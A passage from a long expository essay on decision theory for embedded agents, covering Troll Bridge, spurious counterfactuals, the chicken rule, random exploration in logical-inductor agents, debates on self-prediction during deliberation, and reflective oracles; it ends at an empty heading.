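Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, builds on this worry. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0.

In the first version, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent's axioms are inconsistent. The agent can reason as follows:

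1. Suppose I can prove that crossing pays −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing pays at least 0. So I have proved two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that I don't cross.
3. But I do cross, and I can prove that by running my own program. So my axioms are inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10.
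5. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing pays −10.

The agent stays off the bridge. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded, when it ought to be unsure. He doesn't object to the decision itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its own axioms consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

The decision is also wrong in the second version. The agent now uses probabilities and assigns probability 0 to anything its logic can refute. It crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, stays if it gives staying probability 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility, staying if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields a utility of −10, but crosses anyway. It can't have crossed to maximize expected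 utility, so it must have followed the first rule, and the bridge explodes. Löb's theorem then gives a proof that crossing yields −10, and the agent is certain of it.

Demski's agent would not cross however small the loss from an explosion, because it is certain that the bridge would explode. If the loss were only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risks would cross unless it was more than 99.99999 per cent sure of an explosion.

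*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a similar problem without the troll. Action 1 pays 10 if the agent's axioms are consistent and 0 if they aren't, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that action 1 pays 10. However, the axioms imply that action 1 pays 0. The post attributes the mistake to inferring "its search for a proof succeeded" from "the agent takes action 1", which is reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. In a causal graph, removing the arrows into the action prevents this inference, but nobody has a good equivalent for logic.

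The post argues against a proposal to trust whichever conditional has the shorter proof. Suppose the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length. The proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only with the logarithm of that limit, so raising the limit from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the proof's length. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than the limit, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. The spurious proof that action 1 yields 0 is therefore the shorter one.

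Logical inductors don't clearly avoid this problem either. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that uses a logical inductor and occasionally explores may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, until it notices the proof and stops. *passing troll bridge* finds that a variant whose probabilities jump to 100 per cent as soon as a proof appears probably fails. The original version also appears able to fail, because of a loophole.

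In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, one reader suggested that the agent's reasoning is sane, because if it crosses, it must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. A reply compared the agent to a chess player, who has to judge a move by working out what it leads to, without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise she might reject a good move because it looks mad, even though her own habit of avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

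Demski uses such bridges to test theories of counterfactuals, without claiming that they are common. The test exposes a problem with the chicken rule. Agents need the rule to block ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common, but it also makes them vulnerable to the troll.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests giving up the search for one correct set of counterfactuals. An agent could hold any of a wide range of sets, subject to a few coherence rules, much as people can start with different probabilities. It could then expect to cross safely even after proving "if I cross, the bridge explodes", since the proof no longer has to determine its expectation. This blocks the argument, but as with Savage's theory and the two tickets on a digit of pi, coherence leaves many expectations open, and the agent needs some other reason to prefer the sensible ones.

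### Should a deliberating agent predict itself?

The chicken rule adds a line to an agent's program to keep the agent from knowing its choice. Some philosophers think a deliberating agent shouldn't have probabilities for its own options at all. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi named it "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, a deliberating agent never gives any of its options probability zero, so the formula for conditional probability never produces 0/0.

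In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek uses the example of someone choosing between red and white wine with dinner. In the afternoon she may have had probabilities for her choice, but on Spohn and Levi's view she can't rationally have them once she starts deliberating.

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* sets out two arguments for the view. One assumes that a person's probabilities determine the odds at which she would bet. Suppose the diner prefers white, but only by 50 cents. Someone offers her a ticket for $9.80 that pays $10 if she orders red. Buying it and ordering red would gain her 20 cents, which is less than her preference for white is worth, so she declines. If the ticket costs $980 and pays $1,000, she would gain $20, so she buys it and orders red. The odds are the same in both cases, so her willingness to bet depends on how much she can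 gain and doesn't measure how likely she is to order red.

The other argument is that such probabilities are useless. To compare the wines, she has to know how much she would enjoy each one if she ordered it, and knowing that she is 70 per cent likely to order red doesn't help her work that out.

Rabinowicz examines both arguments and concludes that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. The philosopher James Joyce objects that the first relies on a poor model of how to measure belief. A waiter who has seen the diner order red on nineteen evenings out of twenty can sensibly expect her to order it again. She has the same evidence, and still has it when she opens the wine list, even if a bet is a bad way to measure what she believes because of it. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) replies to further arguments from agency and decision theory, and suggests many uses for the probabilities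 agents assign to their own choices. Levi defends the view against Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

Some of the dispute may be about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the view holds if a degree of belief is defined as a disposition to bet, but fails if that definition is trivially extended. Joyce holds that a free agent needn't match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence about what she will do. Liu and Price regard his position as effectively the same as Levi's, and explain both by what philosophers call transparency. For example, when someone asks the diner whether she will have the red, she normally answers by considering whether to have it, without looking for evidence about herself.

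*Prediction and Decision* (2026) draws a similar distinction. A decision, like a prediction, gives people a view of their future, but that view is based on their reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. In the paper's example, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her they will send her for a walk around campus at lunchtime. She can predict the walk without having decided to take it.

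Vavova describes the view that deliberation excludes prediction as a claim about evidence, that it isn't rational to consider predictions of what you are likely to do while you are deciding. Such a broad claim seems too strict, because someone who knows that she will finish any box of chocolates she opens has a good reason not to buy one. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a general ban on using such predictions, but argues that the standards for a fully rational and strong-willed person still matter to some extent for people who expect to fall short of them.

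### An agent that knows its own program

If Spohn and Levi are right, the diner assigns no probability to ordering red, so the formula P(B and A)/P(A) still gives her no answer. Hájek counts this against their view, since gaps in a person's probabilities would cause trouble for the usual definition of conditional probability. The best response is probably to treat "how likely am I to enjoy the red if I order it?" as a question she can answer directly, without dividing one probability by another. People seem to answer it this way, and doing so gives them some justification for treating their options as open.

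Forbidding an agent to assign probabilities to its own actions helps much less when the agent has its own code. The agent in the five-and-ten problem never assigns a probability to taking the $10, so the ban would change nothing. It goes wrong because it derives the statement "if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 0" from its code. To protect the agent, the ban would have to cover every inference from its code to its output. But Benson-Tilsen studies agents that reason about their own output because this could let them recognise copies of themselves. A different repair would be for the agent to pretend that its choice comes from outside the problem.

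A milder proposal lets the agent reason about itself but restricts what it may assume. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues that an agent should evaluate an option by assuming that it is compatible with all the facts the agent's decision doesn't affect. In a deterministic world, the diner would assume that the past and the laws of nature allow her to order red, then ask what would follow. She can do this because she doesn't know enough physics to prove that they rule it out.

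An agent's code also seems to be among the facts its decision doesn't affect. But if the agent has proved from its code that it won't take the $10, it can't coherently assume that the code allows it to. It could follow Kment's advice only if it hadn't found that proof. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses the chicken rule to guarantee that the agent won't find one. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests instead that such limits may come with being free to choose, in which case a free agent's actions can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent never chooses at random.

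## Does it help to take every option at random now and then?

The agent in the five-and-ten problem never takes the $10, so it never sees what the $10 pays. The obvious remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes an option at random with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the option that looks best. It then literally samples its own decisions by acting on them, as the bandit player does.

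Exploration gives every option a probability above zero, so calculating a conditional probability never requires dividing by zero. It also gives the agent a record of how each option turned out. In the cosmic-ray example, if the agent goes right at random once in every hundred trips, and cosmic rays strike much less often than that, the agent makes nearly all its trips to the right with undamaged circuits and can learn from them what the path itself is like.

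### A bet that nobody settles

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) explains why an agent that learns from experience may need to explore. His first obstacle is that an agent can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take. In his example, an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and gets its expectations from a logical inductor, the market in *Logical Induction* whose prices serve as probabilities. The agent takes the $5 if it expects more from the $5, and otherwise takes the $10. With some logical inductors, it takes the $5 forever instead of learning to take the $10.

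The cause is a trader that starts with most of the market's money. It buys conditional contracts, which are bets that the market refunds if their condition is false. It bets that taking the $5 will pay $5 and that taking the $10 will pay nothing. The other traders are too poor to move these prices, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets on the $5 were correct and the market refunds its bets on the $10, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. A trader that bet on the true value of the $10 would also get a refund, so it can't profit from being right.

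In the comments on the post, Sam Eisenstat noted that the agent would also choose correctly if the market gave probability 1 to everything already proved, because the agent can prove what each bill pays. The example stands in for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove the payoffs and has to generalise from experience. Another reader asked whether one could give some traders enough money to keep each option's probability above ε, without making the agent take the option. Eisenstat replied that the misleading trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10.

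Garrabrant's explorer therefore follows this rule:

1. If the market gives "I take the $5" a probability below ε, take the $5.
2. If it gives "I take the $10" a probability below ε, take the $10.
3. Otherwise, take the bill with the higher expected payoff.

The rich trader now loses money each time the agent takes the $10, and it can't keep losing forever. Eventually the agent takes the $10 all but about a fraction ε of the time. If ε is 0.01, it averages about $9.95 a day, compared with $5 for the agent that never explores. An agent can expect similar results in other repeated problems, as long as no option does lasting harm and nothing in its environment responds to its habits.

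### Keeping the agent in the dark

Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. If it took the $10 on every hundredth day, the rich trader could place its bets on the other ninety-nine days and get a refund every time. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knows it isn't about to explore can treat the situation as a different case, and then has no reason to apply what it learned from exploring.

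The explorer's rule makes the timing unpredictable without a coin or a random number generator. In the talk *What Would I Do?*, Garrabrant explains how with a simpler program, which goes left if the market gives the sentence "it goes left" a probability below one half, and goes right otherwise. As with the claim about the brain scanner, the sentence's price settles so close to the threshold, here 50 cents, that no efficient trader can tell which way the program will go. If the threshold is 0.01 instead, the program goes left about one time in a hundred.

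Garrabrant compares exploration to the chicken rule. But an agent with sound axioms never has to carry out that rule, whereas an agent that explores sometimes takes the worse option.

### What a trial costs

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent spreads its exploration evenly over ten options. It then tries each option at random about once per thousand decisions. If taking one of them loses 1,000 units, exploring it loses an average of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit per decision. That would wipe out the gains of an agent that normally gains 1 unit per decision.

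Learning is also slow at this rate. To have a 90 per cent chance of seeing a prize that comes up one time in ten, the agent needs 22 trials of the option, which take about 22,000 decisions, or sixty years at one decision a day. A larger ε would shorten the wait but raise the average loss per decision in proportion. For the option that loses 1,000 units, 22 trials lose 22,000 units however far apart they are.

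An agent with a fixed ε also keeps losing reward to random actions for as long as it runs. *Density Zero Exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, describes how an agent could explore more and more rarely. If it explores with probability 1/2ⁿ on day n, the probabilities add up to 1, so it can expect to explore about once ever, and a rich trader can afford the loss. If it explores with probability 1/n, the sum grows slowly but without limit, and the agent can expect to explore about seven times in the first thousand days and fourteen in the first million.

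Even then, a trader could bet only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the probabilities again add up to just 1. So the agent adds a small extra chance of exploring for every series of days that an efficient program can pick out. The extra chance shrinks along each series, but slowly enough that the extra chances add up to infinity. The overall rate of exploration still falls to zero, and no trader can find a series of days on which misleading the agent is safe forever.

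*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* points out a gap in the natural proof that such an agent keeps exploring. The proof uses a trader that profits by betting against exploration if the agent ever stops. If news of whether the agent explored comes very late, this trader can run up unlimited debts while it waits. An update to the post says the problem goes away if the agent gets the news within a predictable time on some suitable series of days.

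### Options that allow no second try

Exploring less often helps only if the effects of actions are short-lived. Suppose an agent always has an option like the one that leads to hell in Hutter's example, and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking it at random at each decision. The chance that it has taken the option is 63 per cent by the thousandth decision and 99 per cent by the five-thousandth. Even if the chance of exploring shrinks as 1/n, the agent eventually takes the option. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges that this is a direct conflict, because the agent must never take such an action but the method requires it to keep trying every action.

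*Musings on Exploration* lists some actions that nobody should try at random, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, or overwriting one's own source code with random bits. Usually an agent can learn of such dangers more safely, for instance from small nuclear tests in uninhabited areas. But in the Scary Door problem, from Demski's *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)*, doors of a certain shade of red may hide monsters that will destroy the universe, and the only way to find out is to open one. An agent that explores at random will eventually do so. An agent that refuses may never learn that the doors are harmless and that something useful lies behind them. So an agent can't both be sure of learning the best policy and always do what seems best given its current beliefs.

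A reply to *Musings on Exploration* argues that nobody should expect an agent to handle every trap. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70 per cent and to hell otherwise, while action B leads to each with probability 50 per cent. The agent should take A. It may later turn out that some hidden fact had already determined that A would lead to hell, which would make A a trap, but the agent still chose as well as it could with what it knew.

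One alternative is to explore only when the information is worth the risk. AIXI does this, and *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* recommends it because an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. An agent that weighs the value of information will try an unfamiliar restaurant but leave the button alone. However, whether it experiments depends on its beliefs. *Musings on Exploration* cites a result by Jan Leike and Hutter about an AIXI that starts out convinced that it will go to hell if it departs from a certain sequence of actions. It never departs, so it never finds out that it was wrong. Similarly, if the agent in the five-and-ten problem is certain that taking the $10 would get it nothing, it expects to learn nothing by taking it.

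An agent could also learn from others. *Musings on Exploration* suggests letting a human choose whenever the agent suspects a trap. A reply to the post suggests learning from simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could simulate one with a brain of size 10⁹⁹⁹ facing the same problem and see what happens when the smaller one explores.

In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's post *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant describes an agent that decides at random, once at the start, whether it will ever explore. It almost always decides not to, and then learns by simulating the worlds in which it decided to explore. But this works only if nobody else uses those simulated worlds. A shopkeeper who could also simulate the world where the agent explores by stealing might refuse to serve it in the real one.

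### The honest guard who steals once

Even a long and accurate record can mislead an explorer, because it shows what happens when the agent takes an option unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants someone with too much integrity to steal, even if they thought they could get away with it.

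If the applicant is honest by habit and steals only when exploring, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a single lapse. Suppose the job is worth 100 to the applicant and the stolen goods are worth 20. The applicant then records 120 for stealing and 100 for honesty. But if the applicant relies on this record and becomes a habitual thief, the interviewer will notice and give the job to someone else, so stealing is worth 0.

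The same-result assumption fails here for the same reason it failed for the party guest who stayed late because of a coin toss. More trials don't help, because each one is another theft that nobody expected.

Exploration can also make a good option look bad. *Musings on Exploration* discusses a version of Troll Bridge in which crossing is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5, and an explosion is worth 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses in order to explore. An agent that starts out doubtful about crossing will cross only to explore, so it will see the bridge explode on every trial and conclude that it should stay, although it could cross safely if it simply decided to. The post calls this an unfair test, because one could design a troll to punish almost any method of exploring. The example of the guard's interviewer is harder to dismiss as unfair, since people often judge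 each other by their habits.

### Playing against an imitator

Garrabrant considers this a bigger problem with exploration than the danger of taking bad actions. An explorer can take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it, and other agents may be able to predict only the actions it takes for the first reason. In one of his examples, an agent repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it and is about equally good at prediction. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

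1. The players start by cooperating, and each gets 2.
2. Occasionally the agent betrays at random. The opponent doesn't see this coming and cooperates, so the agent gets 3.
3. The agent concludes that betrayal pays better and starts to betray regularly.
4. The opponent learns to expect betrayal and betrays too, so each gets 1.
5. Occasionally the agent cooperates at random. The opponent doesn't see this coming either and betrays, so the agent gets 0 and keeps betraying.

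Every comparison in the agent's record is accurate, yet the agent has gone from 2 per round to 1.

Garrabrant also gives a variant of the five-and-ten problem in which one can calculate the loss. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent gets the bill it takes plus $100 times the probability that its own market gave to its taking the $5. This resembles Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down some extra money. With ε at 0.01, the payoffs are:

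| What the agent usually does | Payoff if it takes the $5 | Payoff if it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 (market's probability 0.99) | $104 | $109 |
| Takes the $10 (market's probability 0.01) | $6 | $11 |

Exploring lets the agent compare payoffs within a row, and in both rows taking the $10 pays $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and gets $11 on most days, when it could have had $104. Random trials can't show it the difference between the rows, because the market sets its probability without information about whether the agent is about to explore.

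### Seeing too much before choosing

A more powerful predictor could foresee the agent's exploration and reward the agent each time it was about to take the $5 at random. The agent would then learn to take the $5. Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even with such a predictor.

Each day, someone tosses a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands. The predictor doesn't, but it knows exactly what the agent would do in either case. The agent then takes the $5 or the $10. If the coin landed heads, the agent also gets $100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5 had the coin landed tails.

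The best policy is to take the $5 on tails and the $10 on heads, which pays $5 half the time and $110 half the time, for an average of $57.50. An agent that explores at random instead learns to always take the $10, which pays only $10. On tails, the prediction earns it nothing, so it does better with the $10. On heads, the reward depends on what it would have done on tails, and taking the $5 now can't change that.

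Garrabrant admits the problem may seem contrived but says similar situations come up all the time, because people who want to keep secrets have to behave the same way when they have nothing to hide. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice gets a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then gives his honest probability p that it is high. Alice pays p² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and pay nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will pay $1 whenever her card is high. That costs her 50 cents per game on average, whereas never showing her card costs her 25 cents.

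Before the coin toss, Garrabrant's agent would want to commit to taking the $5 on tails, so it would prefer to follow a different decision theory. Updateless decision theory solves such problems by choosing a policy for both outcomes based on the agent's original beliefs, before it saw the coin. But a logical inductor has no complete set of original beliefs to return to, because its early prices may be absurd and it discovers new possibilities as it runs.

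*Predictable Exploration* suggests a partial solution in which the agent explores in a way that others can foresee. If the agent explored by cooperating on predictable days in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its opponent could betray it on those days. The agent instead tries out whole policies, such as cooperating with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other player. An opponent that recognises this policy does best by cooperating, so the agent can learn that the policy works. But according to the post, some opponents would betray the agent anyway, and a shrewd one might do so to teach it to be more generous.

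The agent itself must still be unable to predict its exploration. The post proposes using a logical inductor that has run only briefly to choose a policy, which then determines how to use the results of a longer run. The short-run inductor can't predict the choice, though other agents that think for longer can. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* reports that this method handles several problems that seemed to require an updateless agent, but expresses doubt that it offers the insight one would want from a real solution. The inductor also has to run long enough to choose sensibly, and *Predictable Exploration* says it isn't clear what "sensibly" means.

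### Paying for good predictions

Another approach is to train the predictions about each option directly. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen describes an agent that runs a separate market for each action. In the market for the $10, the traders assume that the agent takes the $10 and bet on what follows. The agent takes the action whose market gives the highest expected payoff. It never divides by the probability of an action, so 0/0 can't arise.

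Traders gain or lose money only on their predictions about the action the agent actually takes. If the agent always takes the $5, a trader that predicts accurately what happens when it takes the $5 can make absurd predictions about the $10 and never lose money on them. Benson-Tilsen says the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals, but offers it as a natural starting point.

Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, proposes the general standard that nobody should be able to systematically correct an agent's learned counterfactuals. In his example, an agent plays heads or tails and wins 1 if its opponent plays the same, but the opponent sees the agent's move first and always plays the other side. After each loss, the agent thinks it would have won with the other move. It ends up expecting ½ from each move, although it always gets 0. If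 it could also earn ¼ by not playing, it would keep playing because it expects ½. The agent's expectations fail Demski's standard because its own results keep contradicting them.

However, the standard can't help with the $10 bill. Demski warns that it doesn't constrain beliefs about actions the agent never takes, since no result ever contradicts those beliefs. So an agent trained this way still has to explore, or get its beliefs about untaken options from somewhere else.

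### A makeshift?

After his talk, Garrabrant agreed with a questioner that it was awful to need such a rule to have accurate beliefs, but he also called exploration the best method available for dealing with problems like spurious counterfactuals. *Musings on Exploration* argues that an agent able to rewrite itself would delete its exploration rule to avoid catastrophe. A reply argues that the agent might keep the rule because it might recognise that it couldn't compare its options at all without it.

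Under COEDT, a theory by Jessica Taylor, an agent may not need to explore to solve some problems. An agent that never explores is given the limit of the expectations of agents that explore less and less. For example, if agents that explore 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent of the time all expect $10 from the $10 bill, the limit is $10, and an agent that never explores can expect that too. Demski concludes that the five-and-ten problem and the Scary Door are different kinds of problem, because an agent can solve the first by reasoning but the second only by opening the door. He doubts that COEDT alone gives the right counterfactuals in games between several agents. A commenter on his post adds that the theory still depends on what happens in extremely rare cases and allows agents to behave insanely in them.

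People don't seem to need random trials to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Comments on *What Would I Do?* suggest this is because people can rely on simple regularities in the world and have already experimented a lot before they face such a choice. Even someone who has never had to choose between the two bills has spent years learning what money buys, while a program that faces them as its first experience has learned nothing yet.

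## Can an agent sample from a model of itself instead?

An agent that explores learns about an option by taking it and bearing the consequences. It could instead simulate taking the option. A driver can compare routes on a map before setting off, and a chess player can consider many losing moves without playing them.

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski separates two things that people call optimisation. In selection, a process produces many candidates and gets feedback on each, but only the final output matters. Measuring straws from a heap is selection. In control, only one course of events ever happens, and every step of it matters. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which gets information from its sensors as it flies but can fly only one path. Judging a controller requires counterfactuals, because we have to compare the path it took with others it could have taken. The bandit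 player is a controller, even though every lever stays available, because she keeps the winnings or losses from each pull.

A controller can run selection inside a model. For example, a chess program examines a huge number of moves but plays only one in the real game. Demski considers this the best known way to build a powerful controller. The weakness is that the option that scores best in the model may turn out badly in the world. If a driver's map still shows a bridge that collapsed last year, she may choose the route across it no matter how many routes she compares.

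The agent in the five-and-ten problem, which takes a $5 bill over a $10 bill, has a similar weakness. It does compare both bills, but it believes it would get nothing if it took the $10. Trying options in a model helps only if the model is right about the options the agent doesn't take, and an embedded agent's model also has to include the agent itself.

### No room for a full self-model

An exact model of the world would include an exact model of the agent, since the agent is part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. If an agent's memory holds a million pages, a page-for-page copy of that memory would fill all of it, leaving no room to model the rest of the world or to think.

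Compression solves part of the problem. A program can contain its own source code, by a standard trick called quining, so an agent can know exactly which rules it follows. But it still has to work out what those rules lead to. Suppose it decides by simulating its entire deliberation and then spending one second on the result. The simulated agent must also simulate itself, and so on without end, so the agent never decides. If deliberating took T seconds, T would have to equal T + 1, which is impossible for any finite T.

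A real agent therefore has to use a rough self-model, such as "I usually leave by ten". A rough model can be good enough for many purposes, but it means the agent's picture of the world is wrong somewhere.

### When the truth isn't among the hypotheses

Bayesian reasoning usually assumes realizability, meaning that the list of hypotheses it starts from includes the true one. An agent too small to hold even one accurate description of its world can't satisfy this assumption in the usual way.

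Demski and Garrabrant list several things that can go wrong without realizability, including beliefs that swing back and forth forever. Suppose a coin is fair, but an observer considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are ten ahead, she thinks the first hypothesis is about 58 times as likely as the second. When tails are ten ahead, she thinks the reverse. A fair coin will keep producing leads of this size in both directions, so she will keep switching from confidence in one false hypothesis to confidence in the other.

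A forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule is still guaranteed to predict almost as well over a long record as the best expert on her list, even if none of them is right. Suppose she gives a weather expert an initial weight of 1/1024. However long the record becomes, she will have given the actual weather at least 1/1024 of the probability that the expert gave it, which is a small loss when spread over thousands of days.

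But this guarantee covers only predictions about what the agent later observes. An agent choosing between two roads also has to predict what would happen on the road it won't take, and it never gets to check that prediction against what happens there. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI has this kind of guarantee for its predictions, but that the known results about how well it acts all assume realizability.

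### Best responses to best responses

Realizability is even harder to achieve when the world contains other agents, because their behaviour depends on what they believe about the first agent. In game theory, an agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they assign nonzero probability to what the other agents actually do.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which this works. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some round, or until betrayed, and will betray from then on. Each player's best response is a strategy of the same kind, so both are right about the kind of strategy the other follows. The players end up either cooperating forever or both betraying from some round onwards.

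Suppose they also think the other might play Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The best response is then a policy that neither of them has considered. They could add it to their list of possible policies, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that a longer list changes the other player's beliefs and therefore her best response, which may also be missing from the list. The players need a list that already contains the players' best responses to it.

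### A question about one's own answer

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the device that Leike and colleagues later used to construct such a list. The paper starts from Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, both run forever. If both could predict perfectly without running anything, the one about to lose would always switch its choice.

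A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers keep the oracle consistent. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle may then answer at random. Leike and colleagues note that every reflective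 oracle has to answer this program's query yes half the time.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It scales its utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(expected utility of action 1 − expected utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

It then asks whether this probability is greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose $100 counts as 1 and action 1 is taking the $10. The probability is (0.10 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.525, so the agent takes the $10.

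The oracle also removes the contradiction in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which one option pays ½ for certain and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the sure ½. Suppose a fresh run of the program determines whether the second option pays. If the program chose the sure ½ more than half the time, the other option would be worth more than ½, and the agent would always take it. If the program chose the sure ½ less than half the time, the agent would always take the sure ½. Both cases are contradictory, so the program must choose each option exactly half the time. Both options are then worth ½, the agent's belief about its own choice is true, and it earns ½ on average.

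Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, for example, each agent plays heads half the time. Each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment, so nobody has to list the players separately from the rest of the world, as game theorists normally do.

However, the agent takes the $10 only because Fallenstein and colleagues assume that it already has a program describing what each action would lead to. The oracle works out what that program outputs, including any part that depends on other agents or on the agent itself, but it doesn't help the agent find the program. An agent that started with a program in which taking the $10 leads to getting nothing would get a consistent answer from the oracle and take the $5.

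### Sampling one's own decisions with an oracle

An agent might learn what its actions lead to from statistics about its own behaviour. With a reflective oracle, one can write a program that generates these statistics by sampling the agent's decisions, and the agent can use them while it decides. Suppose the agent has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and can't see the weather. The program works like this:

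1. Draw the weather at random, either rain or dry.
2. With a small probability, draw an action at random and make the agent take it. Otherwise, leave the agent free to choose.
3. Show the agent a coloured card that encodes the weather and the outcome of step 2. There are two kinds of weather and three outcomes (forced to take the umbrella, forced to leave it, free to choose), so there are six colours. The agent doesn't have the key.
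4. Ask the agent how much utility it expects from each action.
5. If the agent is free to choose, take the action with the higher expected utility.
6. Draw the resulting utility, given the weather and the action.

The agent has the probability of every combination of forced or free choice, card, action and utility. These probabilities depend on what the agent chooses, and its choice depends on them, so an ordinary program that tried to calculate them could run forever. The oracle supplies probabilities that are consistent with the choices they lead to.

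The agent can tell from the statistics which two colours mean that it is free to choose. When it sees one of them, it knows it isn't exploring, so it has to work out which of its forced trials took place in the same weather. It considers all eight ways to decode the six colours and adopts the one with the highest predicted average utility.

In a consistent set of statistics, a wrong decoding can't win by overestimating how well an action turns out. For example, suppose the agent credits leaving the umbrella at home in the rain with results from dry days. It would then leave the umbrella at home in the rain, and the soaked results would soon outweigh the forced trials in its estimate. When the agent is free to choose, it does about as well as it would if it could see the weather.

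This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to an agent that samples from a correct model of itself. It still relies on forced trials to learn about the actions it wouldn't choose, so it has some of the problems of exploration. In a version of Troll Bridge where the troll punishes exploration, this agent would avoid crossing. It would also show Bob a low card in Demski and Garrabrant's card game, because it evaluates each action only after seeing its card. And somebody else divides the problem into weather, actions and results before the agent starts.

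### What the oracle supplies

An agent with a reflective oracle can compare the expected utilities of two actions in a single step, even if calculating them requires predicting programs that contain the agent. This makes the assumption that computation uses no resources true by stipulation. Leike and colleagues show that no computer program can implement the oracle exactly.

They also show that a program can approximate a reflective oracle. The program lists all possible questions and searches for a table of rough answers to the first question, then more precise answers to the first two, and so on. If it can't extend a table without breaking the oracle's rules, it goes back and tries another. Each answer converges to a limit. One can stop the program at any time and read its current answers, but as with the prices of a logical inductor, one can't tell how close they are to their limits.

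A reflective oracle is in one way weaker than a halting oracle, which Benson-Tilsen's agent uses to find out whether a proof exists. Leike and colleagues prove that access to a reflective oracle isn't enough to decide whether an arbitrary program halts, because the oracle's random answers hide too much information. But a halting oracle wouldn't help the players in Matching Pennies, because it can't in general predict a program that also uses a halting oracle.

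The agents also have to use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. The drivers pass safely if they consult the same oracle, but if they consult different ones, each may confidently make a wrong prediction about the other, and they crash. Real drivers coordinate through law and habit, and agents without a shared oracle would need something similar.

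### Learning with an oracle

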